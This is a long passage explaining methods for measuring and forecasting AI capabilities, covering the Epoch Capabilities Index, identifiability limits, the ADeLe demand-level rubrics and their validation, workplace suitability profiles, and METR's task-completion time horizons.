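Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Few models have been run on all the same benchmarks, and older benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses models with scores on more than one to place them all on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, uses this scale to track capabilities over time and look for sudden accelerations.

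According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark follows the logistic curve, with the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope all estimated from the scores. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty and very different slopes:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
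| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the uncertainty reported for any other model is about its position relative to those two. According to Epoch's *FAQ*, the values are arbitrary, the two reference points may change, and a specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

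Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which is the argument for summarising them with a single number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. The correlation describes the models in the sample and doesn't guarantee that training a model to be better at one thing will make it better at another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second pattern in the scores after accounting for general capability.

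A single scale no longer works when people are added to the sample, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this by using four abilities instead of one. Even its rebuilt single-scale version gave models different values from Epoch's. That version used a different set of benchmarks, included groups of people as test-takers, and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately.

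The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than the single scale. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different solutions. The analysts had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

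| | Measurement layout | Item response theory | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Features of each item and a theory of how they affect success | Results of many systems on the same items | Benchmark scores of many models |
| Scale | Units of the features, such as metres or seconds | Relative to the systems and items included | Relative to two reference models |
| Main strength | Explains the failures of a single system and forecasts new items | Finds hard and uninformative items without a theory | Compares models that took different tests |

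### Items that cannot separate two capabilities

All of these methods can fail in a way that more data won't fix. If two different profiles give the same chance of success on every item in a test, no set of results can favour one over the other. Statisticians then call the profile non-identifiable. With two capabilities that are either present or absent, the items determine which profiles a tester can tell apart:

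| Items in the test | Profiles that give the same results |
|---|---|
| N+M only | neither, N only, M only |
| N and N+M | neither, M only |
| N and M separately | none |

Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, discuss the middle case. A system without N fails both items whether or not it has M, so any estimate of whether it has M comes entirely from the prior. As a result, some analyses of a well-known data set on subtracting fractions classified people who had got every answer wrong as having most of the skills.

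The problem is hard to avoid in tests of object permanence (O), because an agent has to move to show that it knows where something is, so no item can require O alone. A tester can still measure O in agents that navigate well, by comparing their performance on items with visible and hidden rewards, but not in an agent that can't move around the arena. Piaget's reaching test has the same limitation with infants who can't coordinate their hands.

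Tests also cannot separate the effects of demands that always occur together. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the high score*, 2025) fitted layouts to entries in a contest that tested cooperation between AI agents. The contest's organisers had labelled 51 scenarios with 16 demands. Three of these, choosing a partner, acting under time pressure and dealing with ostracism, were present in exactly the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues kept only time pressure, but the ability they estimated under that name could equally be the ability to meet one of the other two demands, or a mixture.

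The requirements are stricter when the tester also has to estimate how often systems guess or slip on each item. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out the exact conditions for the case where an item needs all of its listed skills:

1. Each skill has at least one item that requires it alone.
2. At least three items require each skill.
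3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.

A test with one N item, one M item and eight N+M items meets the first two conditions but not the third. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on such a test and found two sets of estimates that fitted the results equally well. The chance of passing by luck was 20% on both single-skill items in one set, but 32% on the N item and 5% on the M item in the other. Replacing one of the N+M items with a second N item would satisfy all three conditions.

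When capabilities have levels, a milder form of the problem occurs if demands tend to rise together. The levels can still be estimated, but the estimates become very uncertain. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities and had two language models rate how much of each capability existing benchmark items require. They dropped two capabilities on which the ratings did not agree. Difficult items tended to be demanding in several ways at once, so the researchers merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight groups. This made the estimates more stable, but they no longer distinguished the capabilities within a group.

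Their layout also had an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. Raising all of a system's capabilities by one and lowering the intercept by one gives identical predictions. In tests with 20 simulated agents, the estimates of each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. For overall level, the correlation was only 0.12 when each agent had its own intercept, but 0.98 when all the agents shared one. A layout fitted to one system at a time can therefore show what that system is best at, but not whether it is better than another system, unless something fixes a common scale.

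When a model infers several unnamed abilities, the pattern of estimated abilities can change from run to run. Arda and colleagues trained one such model repeatedly on the same results, and the ability estimates from different runs had a correlation of about zero. Rotating the estimates to match as closely as possible raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43. Their own method, which uses a fixed table of the skills each item needs, had a correlation of 0.96 between runs. The table makes the estimates repeatable but not necessarily right, because three people who checked 780 entries rejected about one in six by majority vote.

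A tester can look for these problems before testing any system. For capabilities that are either present or absent, Zhang and colleagues list every possible profile with the items it should pass, then group the profiles that should pass the same items. Ten capabilities give 1,024 profiles, which a computer can sort almost instantly. Any group with more than one profile shows which item is missing from the test. For capabilities measured in levels, the tester can simulate how systems with known profiles would perform on the planned items and check whether the fitted profiles match, as Prunty and colleagues did. They fitted the same formula they had used to simulate the agents, so the check shows only that the items can separate the capabilities if that formula is right.

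## Demand scales shared by unrelated tasks

To use results from one kind of task to predict performance on another, a tester needs scales that apply to both. A navigation level in metres helps forecast how an agent will do in a simulated arena, but not how it will do on a chemistry question. If a chemistry problem and a legal puzzle require the same amount of logical reasoning, however, a system's failure on one is evidence about its chances on the other.

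Item response theory can put unrelated items on one scale, but only after several systems have tried them. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each item's demands from its text, so a new item can be rated before any system attempts it. Zhou and colleagues described the method in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

### Eighteen rubrics

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Each defines a demand scale from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (level 5 or above) and gives a description and three example items for every level.

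| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences, such as mathematics; applied sciences, such as medicine and law |
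| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |

In a well-known story, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which of five overlapping groups share members might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

The levels are meant to rise by powers of ten. An item belongs at level l if a random group of 10ˡ people has about a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it. If a share p of all people can solve the item, then

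1 − (1 − p)^(10ˡ) = 0.95,

which makes p about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. Raters follow the written descriptions and don't measure these shares, so real success rates may not fit the pattern.

Three dimensions, which Zhou and colleagues call extraneous, cover features that make an item easier or harder without changing the abilities it is supposed to test:

- Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests. A model may have memorised the answer to an item with low atypicality.
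- Volume is the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Ten simple additions have more volume than one but require no more quantitative reasoning, so this scale captures amalgamation.
- Unguessability is the chance that a random guess or an obvious cue leads to a wrong answer, such as 75% for a question with four options.

Unguessability runs from 0 to 100 and describes the item's format, so it does not count among the 18 demand scales.

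### Ratings by a language model

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and law-school admission questions. Rating every item on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgments, far too many for a panel of people, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics.

To check the ratings, five people rated about 50 items on each scale, then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgments over several rounds. The researchers measured agreement with r_WG, an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. An r_WG of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.7 is a common minimum. The five people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before the discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, which on a six-level scale corresponds to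 a typical disagreement of just under one level. The preprint also labels the 0.86 a rank correlation, but Zhou and colleagues treat it as r_WG in the supplement to the *Nature* version.

Agreement about zeros raises this index. For modelling other minds, GPT-4o and the consensus both gave a 0 to more than half of the items, which is an easy judgment when the item is an equation. Distinguishing a 3 from a 4 is harder, and the average is less informative about it. Some disagreements were large. For a question about the results of fertilisation, for example, the people gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4.

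### From ratings to a capability profile

To find a system's level on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select items that rate no higher on any other scale. For level 2 of identifying relevant information, for instance, they keep an item only if it rates 2 on that scale and no more than 2 on each of the other 17. They discard an item that also requires level-5 medical knowledge, because a system could fail it for lack of that knowledge.

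They then calculate the system's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve to these rates. All levels with at least 100 items get equal weight. The researchers also assume that success is zero at an imaginary level 20, and give that point half of the total weight. The capability level is the demand at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural sciences, this was the 4.3 mentioned earlier.

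In practice, they calculate the area under the curve, which is almost equal to the 50% point if the system nearly always passes the easiest items. For the weakest systems, the area can be larger than the 50% point, so this method can overstate their levels. For example, a curve with a 50% point of 1 and a slope of 0.5 has an area of 1.9.

The 18 levels make up the system's capability profile. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four capabilities, in which a system has levels of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a new item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the levels gives margins of 1, −2, 3 and 2. The second capability falls two levels short, so the tester can both predict failure and explain it. Improving any of the other three capabilities shouldn't help, but reducing the item's second demand to 1 should make success likely.

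The researchers profiled 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Knowledge levels depended mostly on a model's size. Models that generate reasoning text before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is tentative because it is based on only about 300 items.

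### Selecting items and controlling them

Choosing items on which no other demand is higher than the one being studied controls much less than holding the other demands fixed. The other demands can be anywhere from 0 to 2 on items at level 2 of the scale, and anywhere from 0 to 4 on items at level 4. They can therefore rise along with the demand being studied, whereas in an experiment the tester would keep them constant.

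This can distort the profile of a system with very uneven abilities. Suppose a system has more science knowledge than any item requires but can't solve anything above level 3 in logic, and 80% of the science items kept at levels 4 and 5 require as much logic as science. The system would pass everything up to level 3 but only 20% of the items at levels 4 and 5, so the tester would put its science knowledge between 3 and 4. With a battery in which only 20% of those items required so much logic, the system would pass 80% of them, and the tester would put its science knowledge above 5.

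Zhou and colleagues accept in the supplement that their selection rule makes the results depend on how the demands are correlated in the battery. Adding items with new combinations of demands may therefore change a capability level, which qualifies the preprint's claim that the level does not change with the mix of items.

Their defence is that items requiring only one thing are very rare, and that covering every combination of six levels on 19 dimensions would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion. A tester who doubts a particular estimate can still run a small experiment. For the system above, the tester could give the same science questions twice, once as written and once with the logical steps worked out in the prompt. If the system passes only the second version, a lack of science knowledge did not cause it to fail the first.

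ADeLe also misses effects that minimal pairs are designed to detect. Two wordings of the same question would normally get identical ratings, so their forecasts would be the same even if the system passes one and fails the other.

### Forecasting new items

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest used an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability to predict the probability that the model would pass. They compared the forests with two forecasters that used the item's text instead. One was a random forest given text embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising the words. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they fine-tuned to predict passes and failures.

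They ran three tests of increasing difficulty. For familiar tasks, they held out a random tenth of the items at a time. For new tasks, they held out whole tasks, and for new benchmarks, they held out whole benchmarks. The table shows each forecaster's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Forecaster | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
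| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The fine-tuned model did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. The demand ratings also had the lowest calibration error in every test. Their error rose from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks, where the other two methods had errors of 0.11 and 0.12.

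The figures in the *Nature* version are almost identical, at 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. Two captions in its supplement appear to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks, since the preprint's tables have them the other way round.

These averages hide differences between models. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard items to show where strong models fail. They also note that many benchmarks barely overlap in their demands, so leaving one out can remove most items of its kind.

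Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88, which is a different measure. GPT-4o passed 71% of the items, so predicting a pass every time would give 71% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

### Which ratings do the work

The supplement includes tests with fewer or different ratings, which help to show how much the detailed scales contribute.

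| Ratings given to the random forest | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except the three extraneous ones | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only the three extraneous ones | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was. The full set of ratings beat this single rating by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks, where a general method is most needed. The detailed scales somewhat improve forecasts for unfamiliar benchmarks, but much of the forecast could come from a general impression of difficulty.

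The three extraneous dimensions, which measure how long, unusual or guessable a question is, reached 0.74 on familiar tasks by themselves. Zhou and colleagues take this as a criticism of the benchmarks, whose results depend heavily on these features.

None of these forecasts uses the capability profile. The random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's results, so its success is only indirect support for the 18 levels. Zhou and colleagues tested the levels themselves with a simple formula. It turns each margin into a chance of success with the logistic function σ, and then combines the chances:

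P(success) = (average of σ(level − demand)^r)^(1/r).

The average also includes a term for guessing, and r controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The best AUROC across the whole battery was only 0.757, at r = 0.25, with a calibration error of 0.106.

The example with levels of (1, 2, 4, 2) shows a weakness in the formula, which averages the margins across capabilities. Without the guessing term, it gives a 57% chance of success on an item that the system is supposed to fail. If only the smallest margin counted, the chance would be 12%. With 18 capabilities, a single shortfall has even less effect on the average. The example's explanation assumes that one missing capability is enough to cause failure, but the formula that forecasts best doesn't make that assumption.

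### Conflicting claims about reasoning

Common scales can also help reconcile results from different benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason, with some citing high scores on "reasoning" benchmarks and others citing low ones. Zhou and colleagues rated the items in 12 of these benchmarks and found that the benchmarks require very different amounts of reasoning.

One of the models they profiled, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scores close to 100% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K. On the olympiad problems of OlymMATH, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Most of the easy problems rate about 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and more of the hard ones rate 4. A single reasoning level near 3 or 4 would be consistent with all three scores, without assuming that the model reasons on one test and not on another.

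The ratings can also suggest that something other than reasoning explains lower scores. The RIMO benchmark has one set of olympiad problems that require a numerical answer and another that requires written proofs. The RIMO paper attributed lower scores on the proofs to weaker mathematical reasoning. ADeLe rates the proofs as requiring only slightly more reasoning but considerably more verbal expression, and RIMO also grades them by a different method.

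These explanations came after the results. They would be more convincing if the researchers had rated a new benchmark and published each model's expected score before running the models.

### Objections and replies

Many demands rise together in existing benchmarks, which makes it hard to know which capability a level measures. Two of the correlations between scales exceed 0.8, both involving learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues argue that the scales are still distinct because an item can rate high on one and low on the other. This shows that the concepts differ, but a tester with few such items still can't estimate the capabilities separately.

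The researchers also removed most of the items with nearly identical ratings. The remaining 6,179 items gave the 15 models almost the same profiles, so the profiles don't depend on the redundant items. However, removing redundant items may not remove the correlations between demands.

The rubrics describe what a task would require of a person, but an AI system may substitute a different capability. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, for which people rely heavily on planning and learned procedures, while AI systems often succeed by statistical pattern matching. A tester could then credit a system with planning ability it doesn't have. Accurate forecasts on held-out items don't rule this out, because the substitute may work on those items too. The error would appear only on items where the substitute fails and planning is still needed.

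The battery also has very few good items at level 5, and the rubrics don't distinguish any items above that level. The best models passed many of the level-5 items, so some of their estimated levels are above 5. Those estimates depend more on the shape of the curve and the imaginary point at level 20 than on observed failures. The problem is worse for models later than o1, which already passed 84% of the battery. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide items at level 5 or above into levels from 5 to 10+ without changing the current ratings. The existing rubrics also leave out navigation, images and robotics.

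Prunty and colleagues argue that a language model can rate the demands on language models without circularity, because applying written rules is a different role from taking a test and the rules come from human experts. If GPT-4o instead rated items by how hard it would find them, the ratings would predict its own failures without measuring the intended demands.

Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing GPT-4o's ratings with those of DeepSeek-V3. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks. GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models, so its predictability did not come from having rated its own test. They also checked whether GPT-4o disagreed more with people about items it later failed. The correlation averaged −0.06 across the 18 scales but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, so some scales may have a problem despite the near-zero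 average. Language models may also share blind spots, which replacing one model with another would not reveal.

Other researchers have begun to adapt the scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rubrics in work on propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Anchoring the levels to people

If each level is ten times as rare as the one before, then level 4 in knowledge and level 4 in attention should be equally rare among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). They used published human results from five sources, including two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS) and a public collection of reasoning tests (ICAR).

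None of the tests used a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers therefore gave language models each question, a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate, and asked what share of all people would succeed. They converted each estimated share p into a level with

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base, the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. They then compared these levels with ADeLe's ratings and calculated the base that fitted each group of scales.

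| Group of scales | Fitted base | Fall in success over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,024-fold |
| Attention | 17 | 289-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | almost none |

If these estimates are right, a system with the same level in knowledge and attention is further ahead of people in one than in the other. Romero and colleagues take a base near 1 to mean that the high levels of a scale are too easy. It could also mean that the ratings on that scale don't track human difficulty, and changing the base would not fix that. The estimate for modelling other minds had the wrong sign, probably because few items were at the higher levels.

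The accuracy of the bases depends on the estimated success rates. To check these estimates, the researchers gave the language models the success rate of one group, such as younger test-takers, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the group's own rate. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted group rates, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of the questions worse.

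Estimating the rate for the whole world requires more extrapolation than estimating it for a sample that includes the group, and nobody knows the true worldwide rate to check the estimate against. The bases differ enough between scales to cast doubt on a uniform base of 10, but each is a rough estimate.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues used the same approach to study which AI systems suit which kinds of work. They wrote their own rubrics for basic capabilities such as working memory, planning and reading other people's emotions, then used GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash to rate 19,535 benchmark items with them. The profiles cover the eight merged groups of capabilities described earlier.

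The six systems profiled, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed most from the others in planning, with an estimated level of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

Success also depends on the intercept in the measurement layout, so these numbers are not the demand levels at which a system succeeds half the time. Some are also extrapolated well beyond the evidence. Factual memory averaged 5.6 across the six systems, although no item in the merged battery reached level 5. For language, 97% of the items were at levels 1 and 2.

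The researchers also used their 20 synthetic agents to test whether the method would rank agents correctly for different kinds of work. It put 90% of pairs in the right order when all the agents shared one intercept, but 53%, about the same as guessing, when each agent had its own. Like the earlier results for these agents, both figures are valid only if the layout's formula is right.

To find out what work requires, they surveyed employees and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, problem solving and building rapport. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The points, averaged over the respondents, became weights w that add up to 1. With the default settings, a system's suitability score S for an activity is a weighted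 average of its levels c:

ln S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ.

The formula has no term for demand, so the score can't show whether a system is good enough for the work. Suppose that writing a short memo and drafting a merger contract both depend half on language and half on planning. A system at level 4 in language and level 2 in planning gets a log score of 3 for both, although the contract is much harder. The scores can show which of two systems better matches an activity, but both may be unable to do it.

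The scores also do little to distinguish one activity from another. For every activity, employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities, including planning, language and several kinds of memory. As a result, the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities.

People may also overlook capabilities they use without noticing. Few respondents chose object permanence, so it had little influence on the scores, even though it was the systems' weakest capability on average. An activity that depends on object permanence could therefore look more suitable for AI than it is.

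Rating real workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark items would put demands and capabilities on one scale and make it possible to forecast success. Prunty and colleagues considered this impractical because employees would have to rate individual tasks across all their work, and a language model could not easily replace them when few collections of such tasks exist. They recommended using the scores to choose which activities to pilot.

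## Forecasting performance on tasks unlike those tested

Choosing which activities to pilot involves forecasting how well the system will perform them. How much to trust that forecast depends on how the activities differ from the tasks the system has been tested on.

### Four kinds of untested task

Suppose a tester has given a system questions about contracts of 1 to 40 pages. Each question requires using one to four clauses, but the questions that require three or four are all about short contracts.

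| Untested task | Example | What supports a forecast | Items to hold out as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tested range | 15 pages, two clauses | Results on easier and harder items | Random items |
| New combination of tested demands | 40 pages, four clauses | Evidence of how the demands combine | All items with some tested combination |
| Beyond the highest tested level | 200 pages, two clauses | A reason to expect the curve to keep its shape | All items at the highest levels |
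| Needs something never varied | A scanned contract with handwritten changes | Evidence from outside the test | Whole families of tasks |

Testers usually hold out random items, which only checks forecasts for tasks similar to those tested. ADeLe's forecasts, for example, were less accurate when whole benchmarks were held out. Forecasts for new combinations of factors can also fail because the factors interact, as long text and negation do.

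To check forecasts beyond the tested range, the tester can fit the curve to results for contracts of up to 20 pages and forecast the results for 30 and 40 pages. A good match between the forecasts and the actual results shows that the curve keeps its shape up to 40 pages, but it's much weaker evidence about 200-page contracts.

When a new task depends on something the tester never varied, existing results may not reveal a difference that matters. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted equally to the face, as measured by skin conductance. When the researchers showed the face too briefly for them to see it consciously, the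 first two groups still reacted, but the group that had only been told did not. Someone who had tested only the visible face would have forecast equal reactions from all three groups.

Holding out whole families of tasks shows roughly how much less accurate a forecast is on unfamiliar tasks. But if none of the tested families includes handwriting, for example, this check can't show how handwriting will affect performance.

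### Deciding whether a new task needs the same capability

A forecast based on a capability level assumes that the new task uses that capability. Testers can examine this assumption through task analysis, in which they list what the task requires at each step and then work out how performance should change if the list is right.

Suppose a tester uses system A's memory level of 6.5 objects to forecast how well it will keep track of customers' orders. If both tasks need the same memory, A should be able to track six orders but not eight. The tester could check this with a few trials at each number, adding neutral text to the shorter items to keep the length constant. If A fails with three orders, the task probably requires something else, and if it succeeds with 20, A may have another way of doing the task.

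Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, call such patterns "signature limits" and recommend looking at the types of errors as well as their number. In one test for animals, an experimenter repeatedly hides food under cup A, then hides it under cup B while the animal watches. An animal that still searches under A may be unable to suppress its habit, or may just be distracted. Adding a cup C that never holds food helps separate these explanations, because a distracted animal should sometimes choose C.

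Researchers can also check whether systems that do well on one test do well on the other. Völter and colleagues did this for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual or impulsive response. Using data for 192 animals from 15 species, they compared results on the cup test with those on a second test, in which the animal has to go around to an opening in a transparent cylinder instead of reaching straight for the food inside.

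Animals that chose the right cup did no better with the cylinder. The estimate was that they did 18% worse, although the data were also consistent with no difference. Each animal had only one trial on the cup test, which makes its score unreliable and hides any real agreement. In general,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 between them would appear as 0.37. Völter and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each test to measure its reliability before comparing tests.

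A review covering more than 33,000 people found an average correlation of 0.15 between tests of executive functions, the group of abilities that includes inhibitory control. At that level, a score on one test accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores on another, so even tests with the same label can be almost useless for predicting each other's results.

The two animal tests did agree when researchers compared species averages. Species may differ in motivation, for example, which would raise or lower both averages without linking the scores of individual animals. Similarly, AI benchmark scores rise together partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. This doesn't show that a model that scores unusually high for its generation on one test will also do so on another. A tester can check this by comparing models of similar general ability.

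Two tests may correlate strongly because they share a method rather than a capability. Suppose a tester measures memory and planning, each once with text and once in a simulated arena. If the two memory tests correlate at 0.3 and the two text tests at 0.7, the text scores probably reflect skill with text more than memory or planning. This is why Völter and colleagues recommend measuring several abilities, each by several methods.

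### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to forecast performance on long tasks. They describe each task by a single demand, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs a system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula for the task length at which the system succeeds with probability p:

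horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 but only 15 minutes when β is 0.5.

A system may reliably succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail on others of the same length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. It found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if length alone determined a system's chance of success. Tasks of the same length therefore differ greatly in difficulty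 for a given system.

METR's standard formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. The reanalysis replaces this straight line with a flexible curve, on which tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also gave better forecasts than the straight line on whole families of tasks held out from the fitting.

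### Extrapolating beyond the longest tasks

Suppose a system's 50% horizon is four hours, the longest tested tasks take eight hours, and each doubling of length has lowered the log-odds by 0.6. Three continuations of the curve fit the results up to eight hours equally well but give different forecasts for a 32-hour task:

- 35% if the curve is flat beyond eight hours, as it nearly is between 2 and 30 minutes;
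- 14% if it continues at the same slope;
- 5% if it becomes twice as steep.

A confidence interval from the standard formula covers only the middle case. According to the reanalysis, there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line.

By 2026 the best models had nearly reached the top of the range METR could measure reliably. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

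The estimates also depend on how long people took. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, but for 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

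The rate of growth is more stable. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time also stayed almost unchanged, at about 196 days, when METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, although the individual horizons shifted. An error that affects every model equally cancels out of the growth rate but remains in a forecast for one model on one task.

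Extending this trend to future models is a different kind of forecast from extending one model's curve to longer tasks. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be less than about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. That conclusion is uncertain because the estimate's wide interval extended down to 5.3 hours, which would have meant hardly any progress.

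### Messier work and other fields

METR's tasks have clear instructions and clear tests of success. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee may finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

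*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, describes public models' capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

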